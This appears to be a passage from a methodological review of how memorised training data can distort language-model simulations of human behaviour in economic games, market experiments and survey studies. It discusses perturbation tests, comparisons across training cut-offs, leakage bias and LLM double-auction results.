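Researchers who choose their own variants may also unintentionally pick the ones that suit their argument. Manning and Horton avoided this by defining 883,320 variants of the game in advance, drawing 1,500 at random and having 4,500 people play them. In the average game, their strategic agents assigned 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as GPT-4o did without instructions. Because the draw was random, this estimate applies to the whole set of variants.

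### Variants that make the remembered answer wrong

The clearest evidence that memory changes answers comes from puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) took 97 famous puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour, and the question is whether all can end up the same colour. They cannot, and proving it takes some mathematics. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they plainly can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon.

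Every model did worse on the easy versions than on the hard originals. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94 to 63 per cent correct, and GPT-4o from 75 to 20 per cent. Many answers contained steps from the original solution. OpenAI's o1 answered the chameleon question correctly but used an irrelevant argument adapted from the original proof.

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the easy versions with a new story and the same logic, to check whether the models simply could not solve them. For instance, the chameleons became football fans who switch teams.

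| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new story. The logic was the same, so the other version's resemblance to the famous puzzle probably led them towards that puzzle's answer. Some models may have treated the edit as a misprint and answered the original puzzle instead. That would be a sensible reading of the prompt, but recall would still have changed the answer.

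Economic games allow a similar test. In the ultimatum game, people often reject offers below about a third of the sum. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* changed the rules so that a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing, and therefore earns more by rejecting any offer under 40. A model repeating the human pattern from memory would reject offers below about 30 and accept the rest. It would differ from a model following the new payoffs only on offers between 30 and 40.

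In the first design, language models also made the offers, and seven of the nine models responding to them never received an offer in that range. The study therefore gave every model the same series of offers, from 10 to 50 points, under both sets of rules.

Under the new rules, rejecting an offer earned a model 40 points, so to maximise its points it had to reject lower offers and accept higher ones. Only one of the twelve models did this, a small version of DeepSeek's R1 trained to reason before answering. It rejected offers of up to 37 in more than 95 per cent of games and accepted those of 40 and above. Qwen3-32B is the clearest candidate for recall. It had no threshold under the normal rules, but under the new ones it rejected offers of up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, which were 7 and 3 points less than it would have earned by rejecting them. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer,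 even one of 10 points.

An average rejection rate would have hidden these differences. Judged by that average, a model that accepts every offer seems to follow a script and one that rejects almost every offer seems to have responded to the new payoffs, but neither adjusts its decisions to the offers.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma produced a similar sign of recall. People often cooperate for most of the game and defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. In a version where cooperation had the higher payoff in every round, Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. It had no incentive to defect, so it was probably following a pattern learned from the usual game. That pattern may have come from textbooks, which teach last-round defection as a general lesson, rather than from any particular experiment.

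All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and only one had been trained to reason. The results are therefore little evidence of how the strongest current models behave.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on a game in which people do not behave as theory predicts. One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row receives k times a base prize if the choices are Top and Left, twice the base prize if they are Bottom and Right, and the base prize otherwise. Column receives twice the base prize if the choices are Top and Right or Bottom and Left, and the base prize otherwise.

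In equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy. Suppose Row plays Top with probability t. In units of the base prize, Column expects t + 2(1 − t) from Left and 2t + (1 − t) from Right. These are equal only when t is one half. Row's own prize, k, does not appear in the equation, so raising it should not change how often Row plays Top. But in a well-known 2001 study, experimenters raised k to eight times the base prize, and 96 per cent of people playing Row chose Top.

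Foster's six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies at the same prize ratio when they could reason first. They were not repeating the theory's prediction, although in many of the replies Foster read, the model had worked it out correctly before settling on one action. The models may have favoured their own larger prize, as people did, or they may have learned that people tend to do so. Foster also tried k = 4, which was not one of the two ratios taken from the 2001 study, and the models' choices again moved towards Top. Recall of the exact figure of 96 per cent is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a model that had learned the general tendency would behave in the same way.

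### Adding 37 to every figure in a market

A market experiment illustrates how much changing the numbers can establish. Suppose a published experiment has five buyers and five sellers, who can each trade one unit. The buyers value a unit at 140, 130, 120, 110 and 100, and the sellers' costs are 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. At a price of 110, four buyers and four sellers are willing to trade, counting the buyer and the seller who would only break even. At 111 there are only three willing buyers, and at 109 only three willing sellers, so the equilibrium price is 110. The four trades yield gains of 60, 40, 20 and 0, or 120 in total.

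Now the researcher adds 37 to every value and every cost. A buyer with value v who pays p earns v − p. If the price also rises by 37, the buyer earns (v + 37) − (p + 37), which is the same amount. The same holds for sellers. The equilibrium price therefore rises by 37 to 147, and the total gain stays at 120.

A model that recalled only the published price would steer towards 110. In the new market, however, the cheapest seller has a cost of 117, so every seller would lose money at 110. A model that avoids losses would never trade at that price even if it remembered it, and its memory of the price might show up only in low opening bids. Adding only 15 is a more sensitive test, because it moves the equilibrium to 125 but leaves two sellers, with costs of 95 and 105, who could still sell at 110 for a profit. If they kept doing so while other buyers were willing to pay more, recall of the old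 price would be a plausible reason.

A model that recalled the theory would predict that the price settles where supply meets demand. If the prompt listed all ten values and costs, the model could calculate that price, 147. If the prompt showed only the model's own value or cost, recalling the theory could still make the model quicker to accept the going price.

A model that responded only to its payoffs would bid below its value or ask above its cost and adjust when it failed to trade. In a double auction, this also tends to bring the price to 147. Adding a constant to every value and cost leaves everyone's earnings unchanged, so both explanations predict the old outcome with prices 37 higher. This change therefore cannot separate recall of the theory from response to the payoffs.

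To separate them, the researcher needs a market in which a trader earns less by following the competitive prediction. Suppose one seller owns all five units of the original market, knows the buyers' values, posts a single price and pays a unit's cost only if it sells. The seller earns 60 by selling one unit at 140, 90 by selling two at 130 or three at 120, 60 by selling four at 110, and nothing by selling five at 100. A seller who responds to the payoffs will post 120 or 130, while one who repeats the lesson that price settles where supply meets demand will post 110 and earn a third less.

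| Market | Recall of the number | Recall of the competitive theory | Response to payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Every figure raised by 37 | 110, or as near as costs allow | 147 | 147 |
| Original figures, one seller with all five units | 110 | 110 | 120 or 130 |

The researcher should look at the price in this last market, because the difference may not show up in the total gain. At a price of 120, the three most valuable trades take place and the total gain is still 120. Economics textbooks also explain how a single seller should set prices, so a model that posts 120 may be applying what it learned from them. But it must have used the values and costs in the prompt to reach that number.

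### Recognition, brittleness and answer format

The main objection to all but the last of the five changes is that a capable model may recognise a game's structure under any wording. Reversing the expected result best addresses this, because a model that recognises the game and repeats the published outcome will then be wrong. In the study of five classic games, whether a model could name the game did not predict how it behaved in the variants.

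Conversely, a model may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to memory. In the same study, reversing the order in which the two actions of the prisoner's dilemma were listed lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40. The order did not affect the game or its payoffs.

Newer models have this weakness too. When Row's two winning prizes in Foster's game were equal, Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. It chose Top in exactly half of them, as the equilibrium requires, only because Foster had listed each action first equally often.

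Dong and colleagues measured how widespread such effects were in seven economic games, using several language models from 2024 and 2025. They kept the payoffs fixed and varied the framing and style. For each game, they fitted a statistical model to predict choices from payoffs, using data from some wordings, then tested it on a wording they had held back. Its predictions were often worse than those of a statistical model fitted to the held-back wording. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, was more consistent than the other language models.

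Research on reasoning tests suggests that paraphrasing disrupts language models less than other surface changes do. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) found that stronger models such as o4-mini largely handled new formats and paraphrases. In *Brittlebench* (2026), paraphrases lowered scores comparatively little, but other surface changes lowered the scores of every model, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A drop after a careful paraphrase is therefore somewhat better evidence of memory than a drop after a change of layout.

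New numbers can also make a task harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that changing a problem's numbers tests memorisation but alters its mathematical constraints. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026), models predicted what 684 short programs would do with their published inputs and with new ones. GPT-5.2 scored 99 per cent on the published inputs and nearly 20 points less on the new ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99 per cent on both. Gemini's result shows that a strong model could handle the new inputs, which makes memory a plausible explanation for GPT-5.2's drop, but the new inputs may still have been harder for GPT-5.2.

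A variant can even be impossible to solve. One much-discussed study asked models to get growing numbers of pairs across a river in a boat that holds three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that there is no solution with more than five pairs, so the models' failures beyond that point showed nothing about their reasoning. Researchers who change a market experiment should recalculate the equilibrium and check that profitable trades still exist.

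The best protection against these mistakes is to make the same change to an unpublished task. Suppose adding 37 to the figures in a published market raises the equilibrium from 110 to 147, and prices average 143. Memory of 110 might have held prices down, but so might slow convergence from low opening bids. The researcher can run a market of the same shape with unpublished figures and add 37 to those too. If its prices also end up four short of the equilibrium, memory is not needed to explain the gap.

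Answer format needs the same control. Wang and colleagues had four models make decisions in five situations drawn from four behavioural games, first by choosing a number freely and then by choosing from a list of 21 options. The format significantly changed the average decision in 11 of the 20 comparisons. Every model's decisions changed in some of the games.

Part of this effect may arise because the list left out the model's usual answer. In the ultimatum game, GPT-4o always set the smallest offer it would accept at $1 when it could name any amount, but the list went up in steps of $5 and didn't include $1. Wang and colleagues also suggest that a list of options may activate memories of similar questions in the training data, or reveal the purpose of the experiment. Their comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

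The format also affected how consistent the smaller models' choices were. Wang and colleagues scored each model's 25 budget decisions on a scale where 1 means the choices are consistent with pursuing a single goal. With a list of options, Llama 3.1 8B's score for decisions about risk fell from 0.953 to 0.853, and Qwen2.5 7B's from 0.980 to 0.902. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 1.000.

If a perturbation test changes the story and also moves from a free answer to a list, the researcher cannot attribute a difference in results to the story. Wang and colleagues recommend free answers wherever the task allows them. If the published experiment used a list, the researcher can run both the original and the variant in both formats to see how much of the difference comes from the format alone.

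## Comparing published studies with studies the model cannot have seen

Perturbation tests alter a known study. Researchers can also use unaltered studies and compare a model's accuracy on those that became public before its knowledge cut-off with its accuracy on those that became public later or not at all. The model cannot have learned the results of the second group in training. If it predicts both groups equally well, memory of particular results is probably not the main source of its accuracy. If it does much worse on the second group, memory is a plausible explanation.

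*Using Large Language Models to Replicate Human Subject Studies* stated in 2023 that the training data should ideally contain no earlier data from the experiment being simulated, since the model might repeat them. The paper concedes that this is hard to enforce when someone else has trained the model on an enormous body of text.

### Seventy survey experiments

In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments, all preregistered (the researchers had filed their plans in advance) and run on nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments included 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. The team used GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample would answer under each experimental condition, and took the difference between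 the simulated conditions as the predicted effect.

Across the archive, GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. For unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data, the correlation was 0.90. A model that depended on remembered results should have done worse on those studies, so this is good evidence that GPT-4 was mostly not recalling results.

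The two correlations are not directly comparable, however, because a correlation depends on how much the true effects vary as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points and are unrelated to the true effects. The correlation is about 0.89 if the true effects have a standard deviation of 10 points, but about 0.71 if theirs is 5 points, although the predictions are just as close to the truth. If the effects in the unpublished studies vary unusually widely, the correlation could therefore stay high even if the predictions are somewhat less accurate. Also reporting the average size of the errors for each group would reveal this loss of accuracy.

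The work has since appeared in *Nature* as *Large language models can predict results social science experiments*, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlations were again high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the training cut-off, and open-weight models also predicted well. In a second archive of 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. The predictions systematically overestimated the effects. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, puts the predicted effects at around twice the real ones. The correlations do not reflect this error, because doubling every prediction leaves a correlation unchanged.

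Lehr (2024) reports a less favourable result. ChatGPT could simulate known findings but had little success predicting highly novel data. The two results may be compatible, because a study can be unpublished without being surprising. A new survey experiment on political persuasion may resemble dozens of older ones, and a model can predict its result from those without having learned anything about the study itself.

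### How rarely researchers use new material

Few projects have followed this example. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis et al., 2025) reviewed 53 studies that compared language models with human participants, and only one of them used novel scenarios. This count is strict, since an existing but unpublished experiment can be as new to a model as a scenario written for the purpose. It still suggests that most of the evidence for human-like behaviour comes from material the models could have learned.

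*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers usually validate a model before using it for simulation. They show that it matches people on studies with known results, then use it where no human results exist. The match does not guarantee that the later simulations are accurate, because the model may have already seen the known results.

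Hullman and colleagues also discuss a project by Cui and colleagues that reran 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But where the human studies had found no significant effect, the models produced a significant effect in up to 83 per cent of cases. A model that recalled each study's result would have reproduced many of those null findings too. The errors look more like a tendency to confirm whatever hypothesis the materials suggest. However, null results get less coverage in journals, so a model may also have had less chance to learn them.

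"Unseen" can mean several things in this literature. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments and tested them on studies held back from the fine-tuning. As with Centaur, the base model's developer could already have trained it on those studies. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, asked a model to predict the results of 276 field experiments from the published economics literature, so an overall accuracy figure mixes studies the model may know with studies it may not.

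*Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, which covers 125 countries, evaluated its language models on the full sample, on the grounds that out-of-sample evaluation does not apply to models that need no training data. It does apply, but it requires survey data that were not in the developer's training data, and splitting the survey in two would not have ensured that. The researchers also ran three exploratory checks for memorisation.

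### The "no training leakage" condition

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 20 studies. The model was trained on 12 of them and predicts the direction of their effects with 90 per cent accuracy. On the other 8, its accuracy is 60 per cent. The overall figure is (12 × 90 + 8 × 60) / 20 = 78 per cent, which overstates the model's accuracy on unseen studies by 18 points.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give a general account of this error. They show that a model's measured performance reflects its performance on the population of interest only if there is "no training leakage" between the training data and the researcher's sample. In symbols, let D be 1 if the researcher's sample includes text r and 0 if not, let t be 1 if the training data include it and 0 if not, and let ℓ be the model's loss on it, meaning the size of its error. Then

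measured loss − true loss = E[ Σᵣ Dᵣ × ( q(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / q(tᵣ) − 1 ) × ℓᵣ ].

Here q(tᵣ) is the probability of the text's actual status, seen or unseen, and q(tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) is that probability given that the researcher chose the text. E is the average over the samples the researcher might have drawn, and dividing by the expected sample size gives a figure per text. There is bias only if the researcher's choices favour texts from the training data and the model does better on those texts. Ludwig and colleagues compare this bias to omitted variable bias, which arises when a statistical analysis leaves out a factor related to both cause and outcome.

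Suppose only 30 per cent of all studies in the field were in the training data, but the researcher picked well-known studies, so 60 per cent of the same 20 were. For a seen study the ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2, and the term in brackets is 1. For an unseen study the ratio is 0.4 / 0.7, and the term is −3/7. If the error rate is 10 per cent for seen studies and 40 per cent for unseen ones, the bias is 0.3 × 1 × 10 − 0.7 × 3/7 × 40 = 3 − 12 = −9 points. The researcher measures an error rate of 22 per cent, while the rate for the whole field is 31 per cent.

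The size of the bias therefore depends on which studies the researcher wants to draw conclusions about:

| Studies of interest | Share in the training data | True accuracy | Overstatement by the 78% figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The well-known studies from which the 20 were drawn at random | 60% | 78% | None |
| All studies in the field | 30% | 69% | 9 points |
| New studies | 0% | 60% | 18 points |

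Ludwig and colleagues discuss the case in the first row. A random draw from a complete collection cannot favour texts that a developer happened to use, so the result is a fair estimate for that collection. But most people who run LLM experiments want to know about the case in the last row, and random sampling from published work does not help with that.

To test whether economic data leak in practice, Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked it to predict whether each had passed. It was right 91.2 per cent of the time for the House and 92.5 per cent for the Senate. Predicting failure every time would have scored higher, at 92.6 per cent for the House and 94.0 per cent for the Senate, because few of the bills passed. The better evidence of leakage is that GPT-4o, given the first half of each description,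 completed 344 of them exactly.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that the problem extends beyond the texts in a sample, because a model that was never trained on a given document may still have learned from other sources how the events in that document turned out.

### Economic data on either side of the cut-off

Economic statistics suit this comparison because new values appear every month and nobody could have known them in advance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for values from 1990 to early 2025, before and after its October 2023 cut-off.

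| Test | Before the cut-off | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| S&P 500 daily close, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
| S&P 500, direction of daily change | 81% correct | 46% correct |
| Exact date of a day's newspaper headlines | 47% correct | 8% correct |

The precision before the cut-off and the sharp drop afterwards are hard to explain without memory. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the dating of headlines from after the cut-off (last row) as essentially random guessing, but random guesses would hit the exact day far less often than 8 per cent of the time. Some headlines probably reveal their date, for example by reporting an election, or the training data may include a little text from after the cut-off.

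Whether a researcher can detect memory can depend on the measure used. When the prompt included the two previous days' closing levels, GPT-4o's average error for the S&P 500 was 0.50 per cent before the cut-off and 0.64 per cent after it. These errors are close because the index rarely moves far in a day, so repeating the previous day's level gives a small error. The difference was much clearer in the direction of the change, which GPT-4o predicted correctly 81 per cent of the time before the cut-off and 54 per cent after. Errors in predicted closing prices can hide memory in the same way in a market experiment.

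### Telling the model to forget, or hiding the names

Researchers who need older data have tried telling models to ignore anything after a given date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked for US economic growth in each quarter. When the instruction appeared only in the system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation), the model correctly stated whether growth had exceeded 2.5 per cent for 98 per cent of the post-2010 quarters it answered, the same share as for earlier quarters.

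Repeating the instruction in the question had more effect. GPT-4o then declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and its accuracy on the remaining 13 fell to 69 per cent. But worse performance does not show that the model worked without the later data. It may have retained the answer and produced the kind of guess a forecaster in 2010 would have made. Because the instruction changes only the prompt, not the model's parameters, the outputs cannot show which happened. Lopez-Lira and colleagues make the same objection to fine-tuning a model to forget when nobody can inspect what the training removed.

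Ludwig and colleagues tried a similar instruction in their completion tests. GPT-4o completed 344 bill descriptions exactly without the instruction, and still completed 330 when told to ignore everything after the bill was introduced. For financial news headlines from 2019, the number of exact completions rose from 60 without the instruction to 73 with it.

Masking replaces names, dates and figures with neutral labels. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements that company heads make when presenting quarterly results, then asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It identified Apple, Meta and Microsoft every time, and was right for 66 per cent of statements by large companies and 31 per cent of those by small ones. It correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a masked statement about delayed shipments, a large order and a retail network.

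Masking hid the company's identity better in short texts. Given a single masked headline, GPT-4o named the right company in only 7.5 per cent of cases even among the largest firms, compared with 1.4 per cent for random guessing within that group. Masking therefore works best on texts with the fewest recognisable details, but such texts may also lack information the model needs for the task. Masking the Plott–Smith instructions would still leave their distinctive structure of two roles, private sheets and a worked example of profit.

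Correct identification does not always mean that the model has memorised the text. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a month's masked headlines about a company, it named the company in 21 per cent of cases when the headlines came from before the cut-off and 29 per cent when they came from after it. It could not have learned the later headlines, so it must have inferred the company from general knowledge. Identification can still contaminate a study of past events, because once the model has identified the company, it can use what it learned about how the company later fared.

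### Why a few later studies settle little

A common compromise is to report accuracy on many older studies and add a handful of newer ones as a check. If the two figures are similar, the researcher concludes that memory played no part. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show why this inference fails. When the older sample is much larger, the uncertainty in the difference comes almost entirely from the newer one. Its standard error is roughly

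√( p(1 − p) / n ),

where p is the accuracy on the newer studies and n is their number.

Suppose a model predicts 7 of 10 new studies correctly. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true accuracy runs from about 40 to 89 per cent, so the result is compatible with coin-tossing and also with a model that is as accurate on new studies as on old ones.

Even a large difference is easy to miss. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 90 per cent on 12 seen studies to 60 per cent on 8 unseen ones. If each study is scored as right or wrong, a standard one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would detect a true gap of that size less than half the time. A researcher would need about 150 new studies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 70 to 60 per cent, even with an unlimited supply of old ones.

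Counting effects instead of studies makes the sample look bigger than it is. Effects from the same experiment share a topic, design and participants, so a model that misjudges one will often misjudge the others. An archive of 70 experiments with 469 effects therefore carries less information than 469 separate experiments would.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues' data illustrate the problem. Their economic growth data covered only six quarters after the cut-off, and GPT-4o got the direction of change right every time, compared with 97 per cent of the time before the cut-off. That measure shows no sign of memory, but the model's average error rose from 0.15 percentage points before the cut-off to 0.95 after it. They advise researchers with enough later data to use it for their main analysis, and those without enough not to treat it as a check at all.

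### Harder studies, early drafts and uncertain dates

Newer studies may be harder to predict than older ones for reasons unrelated to training data. A 1978 market experiment tested whether a trading rule affects prices, while a recent one may look for a small interaction between two rules. Accuracy would then fall after the cut-off even for a model with no memory of either study. Human forecasters can help separate difficulty from memory if they predict the results of both groups of studies without having read them. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points from the older studies to the newer ones and the forecasters' accuracy falls by 15, most of the model's decline probably reflects harder studies.

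A second control uses two models with different training cut-offs. Suppose model A's training data end in 2023 and model B's in 2025. On studies from 2026, which neither has seen, A scores 70 per cent and B 75. On studies from 2024, which only B could have seen, A scores 68 and B 85. B's general advantage is 5 points, so the other 12 points of its 17-point lead on the 2024 studies may come from exposure. This estimate assumes that B's general advantage is the same in both years. The researcher can test that assumption on studies from other years that both models could have seen, or that neither could.

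Publication dates are poor evidence that a study was new to a model. An economics experiment often circulates as a working paper for years before a journal prints it, and its registration may describe the design and the expected result even earlier. The right criterion is the one used for the 70 survey experiments, that nobody had published or publicly posted the study by the cut-off. Applying it means searching for the first public trace of each study, including conference slides and abstracts.

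The cut-off is also uncertain. Ludwig and colleagues cite research that questions the dates developers state for closed models. They also cite work in which GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without any announced update. Researchers may even leak test material themselves, since a developer can use submitted prompts to train later models. By one estimate, researchers have exposed 263 test sets to OpenAI this way.

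Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. Published weights cannot contain anything written after their release, so the release date is a safer boundary than the stated cut-off. The files also remain available, so researchers can keep using the same model. By contrast, Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku before the researchers had finished the study of climate attitudes, and they ran a later test on Claude Haiku 4.5. A newer model's training data usually extend to a later date, so they may include a study that the original model could not have seen.

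Recording the model's predictions before anyone collects human data removes any doubt about dates. According to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026), GPT-4 predicted patterns in people's answers months before the first person responded. Confidential documents offer similar protection, as Ludwig and colleagues note, if the researcher can show they were never public.

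Even with these precautions, a new study can still have a familiar result. For example, a double auction run next year will probably converge as earlier ones did. Testing whether a model can go beyond the general findings it has learned requires some new studies whose results those findings do not predict.

### Models trained only on dated text

A more radical solution is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. Developers sort documents by date and train one version on everything up to the first year. They then either continue training on the next year's text or start again with a longer window, producing a series of models with successively later cutoffs. Ludwig et al. and Lopez-Lira et al. both recommend such models for work on past events.

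Two existing model families have versions with different training cutoffs. Suproteem Sarkar trained StoriesLM (2024) on American newspaper articles, with cutoffs in successive years up to 1963. Songrun He and colleagues introduced ChronoGPT in 2025, with yearly versions from 1999 onwards.

In principle, a researcher could test whether memory of the Plott–Smith experiment affects a model's results by running the market with one model whose training text ends in 1977 and another whose text runs to the late 1990s, by which time both the article and the textbook reprint had appeared. Neither StoriesLM nor ChronoGPT provides that pair. StoriesLM's text ends too early, and it is a small model that fills in missing words, so it is unsuitable for trading. Every version of ChronoGPT includes text from after the study. Even with a suitable pair, the later model would also be trained on twenty years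 of other text, which could explain a difference in prices. Training two models on the same text, with and without the Plott–Smith material, would better isolate that material's effect.

The date on a document may not apply to all of its text. A web page first posted in 1998 may contain a paragraph added in 2015, and a scanned reprint may carry the original date but include a modern introduction. Training a model built only from older text to follow instructions can also introduce later knowledge, because examples written today reflect current knowledge. Such models are weaker than current ones, since far less digitised text survives from before 1978 than developers now use. If a model trained on text up to 1977 failed to trade sensibly, it might simply lack general ability, so the researcher would first have to show that it can follow the rules of a simple market.

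Nor would a 1977 cut-off remove the theory, which was already in Smith's 1962 article and any number of textbooks.

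## What economic experiments with language models show so far

Two teams have rerun the first market in Smith's 1962 article with language models as the traders. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers could each trade one unit per period. Their values and costs ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, so the equilibrium was six trades at $2.00. Smith's human traders began at an average price of $1.80 and stayed within 3 cents of $2.00 from the third period on. Smith measured the scatter of prices with a coefficient of convergence,

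α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀,

where P₀ is the equilibrium price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of actual prices around it. A coefficient of 10 means that prices typically missed $2.00 by about 20 cents.

*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) reports one market of ChatGPT-4.0 traders. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) reports ten markets for each of three newer models. The table gives average prices, with α in brackets.

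| Period | People (Smith) | ChatGPT-4.0 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.80 (11.8) | $2.04 (4.2) | $2.33 (27.6) | $2.00 (20.1) | $1.94 (24.7) |
| 2 | $1.86 (8.1) | $2.20 (20.0) | $2.29 (18.2) | $1.87 (22.1) | $2.26 (20.6) |
| 3 | $2.02 (5.2) | $2.11 (11.3) | $2.20 (12.6) | $1.96 (18.6) | $2.18 (25.7) |
| 4 | $2.03 (5.5) | $2.12 (11.8) | $2.19 (13.6) | $2.13 (18.8) | $2.26 (20.9) |
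| 5 | $2.03 (3.5) | $2.02 (2.7) | $2.13 (11.7) | $1.82 (15.6) | $2.24 (28.1) |

Jia and Yuan concluded that the models could not reach equilibrium because they did not adapt from one period to the next. A single market with 29 trades is weak evidence for that conclusion. The average price was already $2.04 in the first period, which left little room to converge. Prices then scattered for three periods and came back to $2.02 in the last.

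All five of their coefficients also seem to use the average absolute deviation (in the first period, 50 cents spread over six trades) instead of the standard deviation. The average absolute deviation is never larger than the standard deviation, so the scatter may have been worse by Smith's measure than the table suggests.

Traders who remembered Smith's equilibrium of $2.00 would be expected to open at a price like $2.04. But $2.00 is also the midpoint of all the values and costs, so buyers and sellers paired at random would trade around it on average. Because Jia and Yuan kept Smith's numbers, we can't tell from their prices which explanation is right.

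Struski and colleagues also kept the numbers, but they analysed individual offers as well. On each turn, their program picked a random trader, who could post an offer better than the best one standing. A trade happened when a bid met an ask, and the round ended after 300 turns. The models mostly improved on the standing offer by one cent. At that rate, closing a $1 gap between the best bid and the best ask takes 100 turns, a third of the round.

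GPT-5.4 traders rarely accepted a price before the gap between bids and asks had closed. They averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round and captured only 36 to 67 per cent of the possible gains. GPT-5.4 mini did best, with its share rising from 79 to 91 per cent. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have produced more trades. But Gode and Sunder's robots did well in double auctions without any strategy, which suggests that the problem was how the models haggled.

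The traders' first offers are the best evidence that they were not relying on a remembered price. In the GPT-5.4 markets, traders on the side that moved second almost always opened at exactly their own value or cost. A seller with a cost of $0.75 who expected a price of $2.00 would have no reason to open at $0.75. GPT-5.4 may well be able to state Smith's result when asked, but its traders do not seem to have used it here. The prompts were newly written, so they may not have triggered recall of Smith's experiment.

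### Posted prices

No published LLM experiment appears to have used the Plott–Smith design with its original instructions and comparison of oral and posted bids. The closest is *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), which kept values and costs fixed and changed only the trading rule. Four buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Three trades at a price between 65 and 70 would produce the maximum total gain of 120. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each traded in ten five-period markets under each of five trading rules.

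Posted-bid markets realised 66.2 per cent of the possible gain and posted-offer markets 66.5 per cent, compared with 71.5 per cent in double auctions. On average, the models matched the human pattern of lower efficiency with posted offers. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, capturing 68.2 per cent with posted offers and only 35.2 per cent in the double auction.

In human markets, posted offers tend to favour sellers. But in Chupilkin's markets, posted offers led to low prices, and buyers took 83.7 per cent of the gains. With posted bids, prices were high and buyers took 14.3 per cent. At the equilibrium prices, buyers would take between 42 and 54 per cent. Models that had learned the human result and acted on it should have produced the opposite pattern.

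Chupilkin suggests that the models posted generous prices to ensure a trade. The matching rule may also have lowered the prices at which trades took place. Buyers simultaneously chose one posted offer each and had no second chance. If several chose the cheapest seller, only one got the unit. Trades would then take place at low prices, even if most sellers had asked for more. In the human markets of Collins and colleagues, buyers shopped one after another, so the two sets of prices are not strictly comparable.

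Chupilkin did not run human markets, test for memory, or include oral bids, the other half of Plott and Smith's comparison. The study therefore can't show how models would behave in the 1978 experiment. It does show that a model's success in one kind of market does not reliably predict its success in another. Gemini captured every possible gain in a call market, where the program collects sealed bids and asks and matches them.

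Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet trade an unspecified quantity of an unspecified metal so that the models could not rely on real metal prices. The models could still use whatever they knew about earlier double auctions.

### Bubbles and price feedback

Asset markets separate the human result from the theory better than double auctions do, because people in them often trade at prices far above the theoretical value. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) compared 19 human markets with 18 model markets, three for each of six models. Each model market contained 20 copies of the same model.

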